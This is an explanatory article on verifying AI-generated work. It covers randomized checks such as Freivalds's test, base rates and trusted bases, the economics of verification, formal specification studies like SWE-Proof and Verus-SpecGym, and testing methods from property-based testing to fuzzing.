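# Automated verification of AI-generated work: testing, formal proof, simulation, replication and anomaly detection

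## What checking AI-produced work costs and what an automated check can tell you

Automated verification uses computer programs to decide whether work is correct. An automated check here means a program that accepts, rejects or flags a piece of work without a person judging it. Programmers have long run tests on their software, and engineers have long tried out designs in simulators before building them. These practices matter more now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce code, mathematical proofs, engineering designs and data analyses faster than people can read them.

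A case from late 2026 illustrates the backlog. On 24 November, OpenAI published a long preprint in which one of its models worked out how fast a computer can multiply two matrices (square tables of numbers). Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read it and found a second result that OpenAI had not announced. It concerned the number of logic gates a circuit needs to tell whether a list contains a duplicate. Researchers had made little progress on this kind of question since the early 1970s. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Zamir thinks it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result before publication. OpenAI had released a computer-checked version of part of the matrix theorem, but it did not fully cover the circuit result, so somebody still had to read the text.

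### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Matrix multiplication also supplies the cleanest example of a cheap check. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices A and B spends n multiplications on each of the n² entries of the product, or n³ in all. For n = 1,000 that is a billion. Suppose an AI system hands over a matrix C and claims that C = AB. One can multiply again and compare, at the full price. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper way:

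1. Pick a random vector r, a column of n entries, setting each entry to 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two columns agree, and reject it if they differ.

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, and the test does this three times, according to Raskhodnikova's *Randomness in Computing* (2022). At n = 1,000, one round takes about three million multiplications, while multiplying the matrices again would take a billion.

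A correct product always passes, because A(Br) and (AB)r are the same column. A wrong product can also pass, and *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (Chen, 2026) gives a small example. Let A and B both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that AB has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the claimed product C have rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). Then AB − C has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). If r is (1, 1), the 1 and the −1 cancel, and the check misses the error. The check also misses it if r is (0, 0), but catches it with the other two possible vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

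A single round misses any wrong product at most half the time. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C contains a nonzero number d. With the other coin tosses fixed, changing the toss that multiplies d from 0 to 1 shifts the row's output by d. The output therefore can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two equally likely outcomes exposes the error. Each round uses a fresh random vector, so the rounds are independent, and k rounds all miss a wrong product with a probability of at most 1 in 2^k. Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, some 6% of the number the schoolbook method uses, and miss a wrong product less than once in a million.

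The coin tosses in Freivalds's test are essential because they give every particular error at least even odds of detection in each round. Another family of checks uses no coin tosses and compares fixed sums over the rows and columns of the product, so it always misses certain errors. For example, adding a number to the two diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix and subtracting it from the other two leaves every row and column sum unchanged. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many such faults escape the fixed sums, and that larger matrices leave more room for them.

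Generative AI developed the core of the proof of Chen's main theorem, which states that a check that uses no randomness and must be right on every input needs a number of steps that grows as fast as the number needed for multiplication. The n² check therefore saves work only because it tolerates a small, known chance of error. Some methods of multiplying are faster than the schoolbook one, but OpenAI's preprint shows that the work in any method must grow at least in proportion to n^2.25, so the n² check is faster than all of them for large enough matrices. At n = 1,000 that lower bound is only a few million multiplications, so at this size the check is faster than the schoolbook method but isn't guaranteed to be faster than every possible method.

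### Why most work has no such shortcut

Freivalds's test depends on two features that are rare outside mathematics. First, "C = AB" is a complete specification, meaning a precise statement of everything the work must do. Second, the algebra ensures that a random probe will detect any error at least half the time. Random testing of an ordinary computer program has no such guarantee. A bug may appear on only one input in a million, in which case a thousand random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time.

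With a small change to the matrix problem, multiplying a matrix by a single vector instead of by another matrix, checking is no longer much faster than computing. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on delegating language-model computation and verifying the results, points out that the check and the computation then both take on the order of n² operations, so one might as well redo the computation.

Other kinds of work lie all along this range. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an extreme example of work that is easy to check. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Cook is interested in what this means for generative AI, since an unreliable producer is tolerable where checking is far easier than producing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds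 sudoku as another easily checked task and puts the sum of two 900-digit numbers in the middle, because checking it takes about as much work as adding. Other work is harder to check than to produce. Verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

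A layperson can see that a website's pages load, but can't easily tell whether it leaks passwords or loses a photo when two people upload at once. This makes one of Wei's examples somewhat doubtful. Wei writes that building a site like Instagram takes a team years, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. The example conflates the claim that a site has a specific fault with the claim that no faults remain. The first is usually easy to check, because whoever alleges the fault can point to it. The second takes far more work because it covers every input and circumstance, and it is the one a buyer of AI-written software would like confirmed.

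Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and judging a submitted program takes seconds with good test cases. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests and get them right, but the effort is worthwhile when the same tests can check a thousand submissions, a number AI systems can easily produce.

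### Errors, base rates and what has to be trusted

A check can pass wrong work, which is a *false accept*, or reject correct work, which is a *false reject*. In exact arithmetic, Freivalds's test produces no false rejects, and twenty rounds keep the chance of a false accept below one in a million. When computers round their results, the comparison needs some tolerance, which adds a small chance of both errors. Most checks come with no guarantee about either error, so one has to estimate their error rates by trying them on work whose correctness is already known.

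How far to trust work that has passed a check depends on both the check's error rates and the *base rate*, the share of items that are wrong before anyone applies the check. Suppose a check passes 10% of wrong items and rejects 5% of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 items are wrong, it accepts 20 wrong items and 760 correct ones, so about one accepted item in 39 is wrong. If 600 are wrong, it accepts 60 wrong items and 380 correct ones, so about one in seven is wrong. When the base rate is low, a person who reviews the rejected items may find that most are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, for example, the check rejects 18 of them and 49 correct ones.

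The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must be correct for its verdict to be reliable. For Freivalds's test, this includes the program that does the arithmetic and the source of the random numbers, since a producer who can predict r can construct a wrong C that passes. It also includes the assumption that A and B are the intended matrices. If an analyst loaded last year's data by mistake, running more rounds will not reveal it. Designers of proof-checking software keep the trusted base small by having a short program, the proof kernel, accept or reject the finished proof.

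*Verification cost* is the machine time, human time and residual risk involved in deciding whether to rely on a result. Residual risk counts as a cost because one can often trade it against the other two. For example, running forty rounds of Freivalds's test instead of twenty doubles the machine time and brings the chance of missing an error below one in a trillion. For most AI-produced work, human time is the largest part of this cost, and much of the skill in designing checks is deciding which questions a person no longer has to look at.

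The main types of automated check provide different kinds of information. Tests show how a program behaves on the inputs tried, but not on any others. A proof checker determines whether a stated theorem follows from its assumptions, which doesn't help if the theorem is the wrong one. A simulation predicts how a design or a robot would behave, and the prediction is only as good as the underlying model of the world. Rerunning the original code on the original data shows whether the reported numbers come out again, though the analysis may still be bad. An anomaly screen flags items that look unusual, which is a reason to investigate them but far from enough to conclude that something is wrong.

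### An economic argument that checking will fall behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that as AI makes work cheaper to produce each year, the cost of checking it will not fall as fast. Their model orders all the tasks in an economy by how hard they are to automate and gives each task i two costs. The cost to automate is i/K, where K is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify is w × t(i)/S, where w is an expert's wage, t(i) is the time until the truth about a result comes out, and S is the expert's stock of experience. That time ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture-capital investment. Delay raises the cost even when the work is quick to read, because the person who signs off remains answerable until the outcome is known.

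Firms automate a task when the cost of automating it is below the wage, and they can afford to check it when the cost of verifying it is below a fixed budget B. Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that meet the first condition minus the share that meet the second. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of verifying it. As K grows, the automated share rises towards 100%, while the checkable share stays at the level set by human experience. The checkable share may even shrink, since experts learn by doing the routine work that AI takes over. Paying for more expertise may not help, because although experienced people check faster, each check costs more if their wages rise faster than their speed.

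The measurability gap is the difference between two totals, so it can understate how much AI work people cannot affordably check. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks, people can affordably check 50%, and only 30% fall in both groups. The gap is then 10 percentage points, but half of the tasks AI can cheaply do, 30 points out of 60, have no affordable check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and identify the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify as the real source of danger.

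How much the argument proves depends on its assumptions. The core model takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. The delay t(i) stays fixed unless somebody invests in shortening it, for example by building a good test suite or simulator. The paper allows for such investment as one way to expand what people can check. It also classifies any check that becomes measurable, such as passing a unit test (a test of one small piece of a program), as part of execution. Its "verification" is therefore whatever remains for people after the automated checks have run, which makes it less surprising that this remainder resists automation.

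The paper also considers handing the remaining checks to AI. In its model, the cost of AI verification falls as computing power grows, so price is no obstacle. The paper's objection is that an AI checker trained on the same material as the AI producer will miss the same plausible mistakes. The model represents this as a penalty, which the paper assumes is much larger than one. The worry is reasonable when one language model grades another, but it applies much less to Freivalds's test or a proof kernel, which follow fixed rules and have no training data.

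Catalini and colleagues also did not fit any of the model's parameters to data. They cite studies of employment and AI adoption to support it, but the curves in their plots are illustrations. The paper gives a good reason to expect trouble wherever the truth takes years to emerge, but it can't be used to estimate how large the gap is today or how fast it is growing in any particular field.

### What developers report

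Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) draws on 1,149 people, most of them software engineers, who had used AI at work in the past year. They estimated that 42% of the code they contributed was AI-generated or written with significant AI help. Sonar's main finding is that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always check it before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record). Sonar calls this gap "verification debt", a term it takes from Werner Vogels, then Amazon's chief technology officer.

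Sonar sells code-checking tools and promotes one of them in a chapter of the report, so its framing deserves scrutiny. Both headline numbers separate people who "completely agree" from everyone else on a five-point scale. The 96% figure counts everyone who didn't completely agree that AI code is correct, including those who somewhat agreed, so it may well include disciplined developers who trust AI code about as much as a colleague's. The 48% figure counts only those who completely agreed that they always check, and leaves out those who somewhat agreed. Splitting the scale this way makes distrust look nearly universal and checking look rare.

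The answers about effort are harder to dismiss. Of the respondents, 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a human colleague's, and 27% said it takes less. And 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and errors of that sort slow human reviewers down. These are opinions from October 2025 about models that newer ones have since replaced, and Sonar did not measure how often the code was wrong, so the survey provides no base rate. It also doesn't show which kinds of work people were leaving unchecked. While 88% said their teams used AI for prototypes and experiments and 58% for business-critical services, the question about checking did not separate the two.

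## Writing down what counts as correct

Nobody can measure an error rate before deciding what counts as an error. If an AI system multiplies matrices A and B to get C, the result is correct when C equals AB. Most requests to an AI system are less exact. "Sort this list" and "stop the form from crashing" leave details open, and somebody has to turn them into a precise statement before a program can check the result. Tests, proofs and simulations compare the work with that statement rather than with what the user had in mind.

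Sorting a list of numbers shows how easily a specification can go wrong. A first attempt might require only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 would meet this requirement, and so would one that always returns an empty list, which has no numbers to compare.

The repair is to add that the output contains the same items as the input. Even this needs care. If it means only that the same values appear in both lists, a program may turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and lose an item. The precise version counts the items. For an input x and an output y:

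- y[i] ≤ y[i+1] for every position i that has a right-hand neighbour
- count(v, y) = count(v, x) for every value v

For any list of numbers, exactly one output meets both requirements. Any sorting method that gets the right answer satisfies the specification. A person can check the specification's two lines without reading the program.

### How specifications go wrong

A specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* states which inputs the program has to handle, and the *postcondition* states what must be true of the output. Mistakes in either part can make the specification too weak, too strong, vacuous or unfaithful.

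A specification is *too weak* if a wrong program satisfies it. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order". A specification is *too strong* if it rejects a correct program. If it requires each item to be "smaller than" the next, rather than "no larger than" the next, no program can sort the list 2, 2 acceptably. People tend to notice a specification that is too strong, because correct work keeps failing. A weak one causes false accepts, which nobody notices until the program does something wrong.

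A *vacuous* specification has a precondition that no input can meet. Suppose it requires the input list to be in strictly rising order and to contain a duplicate. Either condition could make sense alone, but no list meets both. The postcondition only has to hold for permitted inputs, and there are none, so every program passes. A precondition that excludes only some real inputs also makes the specification too weak. If it rules out lists with duplicates, for example, a program that loses duplicates will pass.

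An *unfaithful* specification covers only part of what its author intended. Suppose a shop wants its orders sorted by date, and somebody represents the orders as a plain list of dates. The two requirements above are exactly right for the dates, but a program can meet both by sorting the date column of a spreadsheet and leaving the customers' names where they were, which attaches the wrong date to most orders. Stricter rules about dates can't fix this, because the specification doesn't include the names.

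### Testing the specification itself

A specification is also a piece of work that somebody can get wrong, so it needs tests of its own:

1. Check the known buggy version of the program. The specification must reject it.
2. Plant small faults in a correct version, one at a time. The specification should reject the faulty copies.
3. Check several correct versions written in different ways. The specification must accept them all.
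4. Have a person or an AI system try to write a wrong program that the specification accepts.

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) applied all of these tests to specifications for 500 real software issues. They used verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that code meets its specification on every permitted input.

If a user has complained that a sorting function loses duplicates, the obvious first test of a specification is whether it rejects the broken function. The specification "the output is in order" accepts it, so it is too weak. A vacuous specification accepts it too. Ma and colleagues collected 1,709 models of the code as it stood before the fixes and kept a specification only if the verifier rejected the old code. They tested separately for vacuity by adding a plainly false claim to the end of the correct program. A verifier can prove such a claim only if no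 permitted input ever reaches that point, so a specification passes this test only if the proof fails.

Planting faults is called mutation testing, and programmers also use it to judge their test suites. A typical fault swaps a plus for a minus. Across the 500 issues and a second set of larger ones, the verifiers rejected 25,163 of 25,457 faulty copies, or about 99%. Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject only 80%, because some planted faults are harmless. Changing "<" to "≤" in a program that sorts plain numbers may make it swap two equal numbers, but the output stays the same, so a specification that rejected this change would be too strong.

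Trying several correct versions catches specifications that have copied the details of one program. For the two sets of issues together, AI systems wrote 23,482 trial programs, about a third of them correct, and the verifiers accepted every correct program and rejected every wrong one. The score was perfect because Ma and colleagues required it for inclusion and sent back any specification that failed. A verifier that finds no proof may have run out of time, so with two of their three verifiers, a wrong program counted as rejected only if there was a concrete input on which it broke the specification.

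Deliberate attacks find holes that small random faults miss. One of the issues concerns Django, a popular framework for building websites. When a program deletes a database record, Django should also clear the record's identifier in memory, but a shortcut for simple deletions did not. Although the fix is a single line, AI attackers found two wrong programs that an early version of the specification accepted. Both read running totals from the database, which in real code would require an extra query that the shortcut is supposed to avoid. Ma and colleagues rewrote the specification so that the program could not access those totals.

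The final specification was then tested against twenty programs meant to break it. The verifier rejected eighteen, could not translate one, and accepted one that cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed. That program also passed Django's own tests, so it was a correct program written differently. Without the check against Django's tests, every unusual but correct program would look like a hole in the specification. Running all the trial programs took 87 hours of machine time, while verifying the released specifications took 8.4 hours.

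### Results on 500 real software issues

The 500 issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the project's own fix and a set of hidden tests. AI agents with access to the fix and the tests wrote the specifications for three verifiers: Nagini, which checks Python code annotated with preconditions and postconditions; Velvet, a small programming language inside the proof assistant Lean; and Lean itself. Ma and colleagues then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, with varying amounts of help.

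Without help, Claude wrote patches (code changes) that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. An AI auditor then searched each passing patch for an input on which it misbehaved. An input counted only if a test built from it failed on Claude's patch and passed on the project's own fix. After the audit, 58.2% of the issues still had an accepted patch.

The drop of 26.8 points is a share of all 500 issues. Of these, 425 had patches that passed the tests, and the auditor overturned 134, or 31.5% of the passing patches. Ma and colleagues describe the 26.8% as a share of the passing patches, which understates the problem. By the auditor's verdicts, a developer who relied on the hidden tests alone would accept nearly one wrong patch for every two right ones.

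This estimate could be too high or too low. The auditor treated the project's fix as correct, so it may have overturned some patches that differed only where the issue left a choice, although the procedure was meant to discard such findings. It may also have missed incorrect patches, because a patch survived whenever the auditor's search found nothing or ended without a clear answer. An appendix also states that nobody has run this audit on the unaided patches, which contradicts two of the paper's tables. In a similar audit, Claude had written both the patches and a set of plain-English requirements, and between 29% and 32% of the patches that passed the tests were overturned, so an effect of this size is at least plausible.

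The table shows how different kinds of help changed the share of issues where Claude's patch passed the hidden tests. The ranges cover the three verifiers.

| Help given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Issues with a passing patch |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The names of the functions and files to edit | 88.2% |
| A correct specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |

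A correct specification raised the average to 95.1%. Part of the gain came from the hint about where to edit, which any specification of particular functions gives. Beyond that hint, the specification added about 7 points in the main comparison and about 4 points in four repeated runs with Nagini. The agents that wrote these specifications had seen the answer, so a team that starts from the bug report alone may not be able to write specifications that help as much.

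When Claude had to write its own specification, it passed the tests no more often than without one. With Nagini it also read about 438,000 tokens (word fragments) per issue instead of 200,000. The specifications were the weak point, since Claude had little trouble proving that its programs met them, and its patches nearly always matched the programs it had verified.

Ma and colleagues examined this separately by asking Claude for a specification without a patch. Three AI auditors judged each specification by majority vote, and an average of 56% passed (46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean). The auditors found 42.5% of the specifications unfaithful, 13.1% too strong and 3.9% too weak, and some had more than one of these faults. In the four runs with Nagini, no specification failed the check for vacuity.

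Claude wrote an unfaithful specification for another Django issue, in which a visitor could crash a date form by entering the year 1234567821345678. Claude's patch stopped the crash, and its specification required the program to return a fallback value for any date that the system rejects. The verifier accepted it on the first attempt. But the project's own fix returns "0-0-0" when a number is too large, so that the form reports an invalid date. Claude's patch returned "1234567821345678-1-1" and failed the hidden tests. Both fixes satisfied Claude's specification because it didn't cover the returned text. In a separate run that asked only for a specification, Claude left out the text again, and all three auditors rejected the result for that reason alone.

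The auditors could see the project's fix and the names of the hidden tests, while Claude had only the bug report and the existing code. The parts of the bug report that Ma and colleagues quote describe the crash but don't mention "0-0-0". Some of the 42.5% therefore probably reflects information that was missing from the requests and that the model could not have supplied by being more careful.

### How far to trust AI auditors

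The auditors were themselves language models, and Ma and colleagues call their verdicts evidence rather than proof. The auditors could run trial programs through the verifier, and nearly every vote drew on at least one run. With Nagini, all three agreed on 82% of the specifications. Catalini and colleagues warned that models with similar training can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

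Better evidence comes from comparing the auditors' verdicts with test results they had not seen. The auditors judged specifications that Claude had written for Nagini alongside its patches. Of the patches whose specifications failed the audit, 22.3% also failed the hidden tests, compared with only 2.1% of those whose specifications passed. The audit evidently helps predict which patches are faulty, so a team could use it to decide which ones to read closely. If the auditors could again consult the project's fix, however, a team checking new code should expect less accurate verdicts.

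Ma and colleagues also conclude that specifications must be formal to close the gap left by the tests, but their experiment does not establish this. With requirements in structured English, Claude passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of the issues, more than with any formal specification. An AI audit then cut this to 80.0%. With formal specifications, the rate fell by only 0.9 points when Claude also had to produce a verified program that matched the patch. These two drops come from different checks and are not comparable, because nobody ran the auditor's search for failing inputs on the patches written from formal specifications.

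Results on larger tasks give further reason for doubt. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on 242 issues from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix adds or changes 146 lines instead of 14. Without help, Claude passed the tests on 61.2% of the issues, but the audit overturned more than 70% of those passing patches, leaving 17.4%. Formal specifications did not improve the test pass rate, which was 55.8% to 59.9%, while English requirements raised it to 73.1%. The formal specifications described only the core of each change and may have drawn Claude's attention away from the rest. English requirements can cover more with little effort, such as existing behaviour that the change must preserve. For 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Ma and colleagues could build no formal specification for any of the verifiers, mostly because the change only renamed or moved code without altering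 what it computed.

### Testing specifications on examples

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests specifications by running them, so it doesn't need AI auditors. For each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, a model writes a specification made up of two functions. One checks whether an input is valid, and the other checks whether an output is correct for that input. The specification passes if it accepts every valid input and correct output in a hidden collection and rejects every invalid input and wrong output.

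The hardest examples come from contestants on Codeforces, who can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input designed to break it. If the program gives a wrong answer, Agarwal and colleagues add the input and the wrong answer to the examples that a specification must reject. If the site rejects the input as invalid, they add it to their set of invalid inputs.

They illustrate the method with the task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. Counting from zero, the leftmost 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is at position 1. A specification that only requires the chosen position to hold a 20 is too weak because it also accepts position 3. One that requires the list to be strictly increasing rejects this valid input.

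The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every example for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, while three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Each model had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The leading developers have since released stronger models. Many of the weakest models' failures were errors in using the specification language, which are weak evidence about whether the model understood the task.

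GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored much higher, at 76.6%, if the specifications only had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs. Nearly a quarter of the specifications that did so also accepted at least one invalid input or incorrect output.

Writing a correct program did not guarantee a correct specification either. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, all with a single correct output for each input. The same model solved 153 of them when asked for an ordinary program. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the examples had shown to be wrong. That miss rate of 26% is a good reason not to rely on a single model's judgment, though the auditors in SWE-Proof may well do better because they voted in threes and could run trial programs.

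The two papers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. Ma and colleagues call a specification unsound if it is too strong, while Agarwal and colleagues use the word for one that is too weak.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses examples but requires proofs about them. The researchers work with the proof assistant Rocq and 164 short exercises from HumanEval, an older programming benchmark. One exercise is to sort only the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others in place. The researchers' specification requires the output to contain the same items as the input, match it at the other positions, and be in rising order at every third position. For the input [9, 1, 8, 4], only [4, 1, 8, 9] satisfies it.

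The models' scores in this study ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These low scores partly reflect the models' skill at proving, because a specification passes only with a machine-checked proof that it accepts each correct example, and each exercise has 756 such examples on average. When Yang and colleagues tested their own specifications this way, the best model completed all the proofs for only 30.49% of them. A score of 28.05% is therefore close to the highest possible under this method, and it can't be read as the share of specifications that were correct.

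The method may also miss some weak specifications. Yang and colleagues ask a model whether the specification accepts a wrong output and attempt a proof only if the answer is yes, so a weak specification passes if the answer is mistakenly no. Agarwal and colleagues avoid both problems by running the specification, but this works only for specifications that a computer can execute.

### What the request leaves out

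Competition problems are unusually complete because contestants need to know exactly what the judges will accept, but most requests leave more unstated. Suppose two shop owners both ask an AI system to "sort my orders by date", but one wants the newest orders first and the other wants the oldest first. A tool that checks a specification against only these words must give both owners the same verdict, so whether it approves or rejects "oldest first", it will be wrong for one of them. Improving the tool can't fix this, because the request doesn't contain the information it needs.

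Context can help a system guess what the owner wants. For example, the first owner's earlier reports may all start with the newest order. But context cannot prove that the guess is right, and writing out the intention more fully produces a longer specification, which somebody still has to compare with what the owner wanted. Ma and colleagues accept this limit for their own specifications, and mathematicians face it when they check that a formal theorem states the claim they had in mind.

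Examples rule out some of the possible readings of a specification. One example with orders from two different days settles whether the newest or the oldest comes first, but the owner needs another to settle what to do with two orders from the same day. The most useful examples are those on which plausible specifications disagree, and they should include wrong outputs as well as right ones. No finite set of examples settles every case, because two specifications can agree on all of them and differ on the next input.

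A tool can look for useful questions automatically by having a model write several specifications independently, searching for an input on which they disagree, and asking the user which output is right. Claude's results suggest that its specifications would often disagree. Over four runs with Nagini, they passed the audit every time on 24% of the issues, never on 28%, and only sometimes on the other 49%. But comparing specifications can't reveal anything that all of them omit, such as the text "0-0-0" that Claude left out twice. None of the three studies let the models ask a user questions, so they don't measure how many mistakes this would prevent.

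It also matters whom the tool asks. One issue in SWE-Proof concerns scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, which could return a first threshold above 1 where users expected a probability. The person who reported the problem suggested capping the thresholds at 1. The maintainers made the first threshold infinite instead, and the hidden tests require that. A specification that followed the report would have rejected the project's real fix. Asking "Should the first threshold be 1 or infinity?" would have exposed the disagreement, but the reporter would probably have answered 1, and only the maintainers could have given the answer the tests required.

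Such questions can also save users from having to read the specification. In SWE-Proof, the median specification file is 100 to 151 lines long, depending on the verifier, including a reference program and notes for the proof, while the median fix adds or removes seven lines. For a change that small, reading the specification would take longer than reading the patch, and most users could answer a question about one particular input without being able to read either.

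## Running tests on AI-written code

A test runs a program on some input and uses an *oracle* to check the result. The oracle can be an expected answer, a second program, a general rule or the requirement that nothing crashes. A test can miss a fault because it never tries an input that exposes the fault, or because its oracle accepts a wrong result. The second problem is common when AI systems write the tests.

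### Example tests

The simplest test is one input with its expected output. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a sorting function, which should turn 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3. Such a test takes a minute to write, and anyone who knows what the program is for can check it. But somebody has to know the right answer, and the test covers only that one input.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Django, which had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. Django's own fix converts the password to text first. Django's test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI-written patches passed without converting it. Those patches would fail on a site that stores its password as a number.

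Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests run. *Statement coverage* is the share of lines that the tests execute, and *branch coverage* is the share of outcomes they reach wherever the program chooses between paths. Neither would have revealed the password fault, because the test ran the faulty line. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test can execute a changed line without checking the behaviour it affects.

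An easy way to check a new test that comes with a fix is to run it on the old code, where it should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines speed improvements that AI agents wrote and open-source projects accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the improvement also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests can still serve as *regression tests*, which confirm that a change has not broken existing behaviour, but they are not evidence that the program got faster.

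### Comparison with a reference program

Writing an expected answer for every input soon becomes tedious. *Differential testing* avoids this by running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The second program may be an older version, a rival library, or a slow version simple enough to trust. The method works well when an AI system speeds up working code or translates it into another language, because the old code can serve as the reference.

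ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, gives an AI agent a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the database system SQLite. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, an AI agent also wrote the tests, and each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. The dummy screens out tests so loose that any program would pass them.

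If the reference is wrong, a program with the same fault will pass. The comparison can also reject correct work. If a shop doesn't mind how its software arranges two orders from the same day, a sorting program that arranges them differently from the reference is correct but fails. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a difference as a reason to look more closely, and call the program wrong only after somebody has checked the requirement. Comparing the code itself would be worse. In a study they cite, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developers' own fixes.

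### Property-based tests

Even without a reference to compare against, a tester can often state a rule that every output must obey. A *property-based test* combines such a rule with a description of the permitted inputs. A library such as Hypothesis, for Python, then generates many of these inputs and looks for one whose output breaks the rule.

The hard part is choosing strong enough rules. Imperial College London's property for the sorting function checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass no matter how many inputs the library generates.

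Some useful rules for testing code can be checked without knowing the right answer. For example, decoding an encoded message should return the original, and sin(π − x) should equal sin(x). But incorrect code can easily satisfy these rules by accident. An encoder and decoder that both leave the message unchanged satisfy the first, and a sine function that always returns zero satisfies the second.

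In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties that the code was supposed to have, and tested them with Hypothesis. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the test or the code was at fault, and reported only what it judged to be real bugs. One reported bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, which sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that should never produce them. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

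The agent wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. They considered only 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The reports were difficult to judge. Before the reviewers discussed them, their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI grader helped to set priorities, since 18 of the 21 reports it gave full marks were valid.

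Some false alarms arose because the agent mistook deliberate choices for faults. For example, it reported that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports more than one calendar, though they agreed it was confusing.

The agent's computing bill was $5,474, or $5.56 for each of its 984 reports. In a sample of 50 reports, 56% were valid, which implies $9.93 per valid bug. Maaz and colleagues call this an upper bound because developers who know their own code could choose better targets. But it could also be too low, because the sample came from the top 80% of reports as ranked by an AI grader, and the share of valid reports among all 984 may be smaller. The figure also leaves out the time people spend reading reports. If an engineer paid $60 an hour needs 20 minutes per report, reading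 costs $20 per report, or about $36 per valid bug.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and memory errors. A fuzzer may start with a few valid files and corrupt them at random. Many fuzzers keep any input that runs code earlier inputs didn't reach, then alter it further. Nobody has to write expected outputs, so a fuzzer can run unattended. Fuzzing is particularly useful for code that reads files or messages from untrusted sources.

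Fuzzing misses faults that produce a wrong answer without a crash. A fuzzer that submitted huge numbers to the Django date form would have found the crash on the year 1234567821345678. It would also have passed Claude's faulty patch, which stopped the crash but returned the wrong text. Fuzzers can also fail to get past a program's first checks on its input. If a file format includes a checksum (a number calculated from the rest of the file), the program rejects almost every file the fuzzer has altered, and the code after the check never runs. Programmers often turn such checks off while fuzzing.

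### What a run of passes shows

If a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, the chance that it passes n tests drawn independently and at random from those inputs is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. So a program that fails at least 1% of the time would pass 300 such tests in a row less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore say that, after 300 passes, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

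The general rule comes from asking which failure rate would give n straight passes a probability of exactly 5%:

1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.
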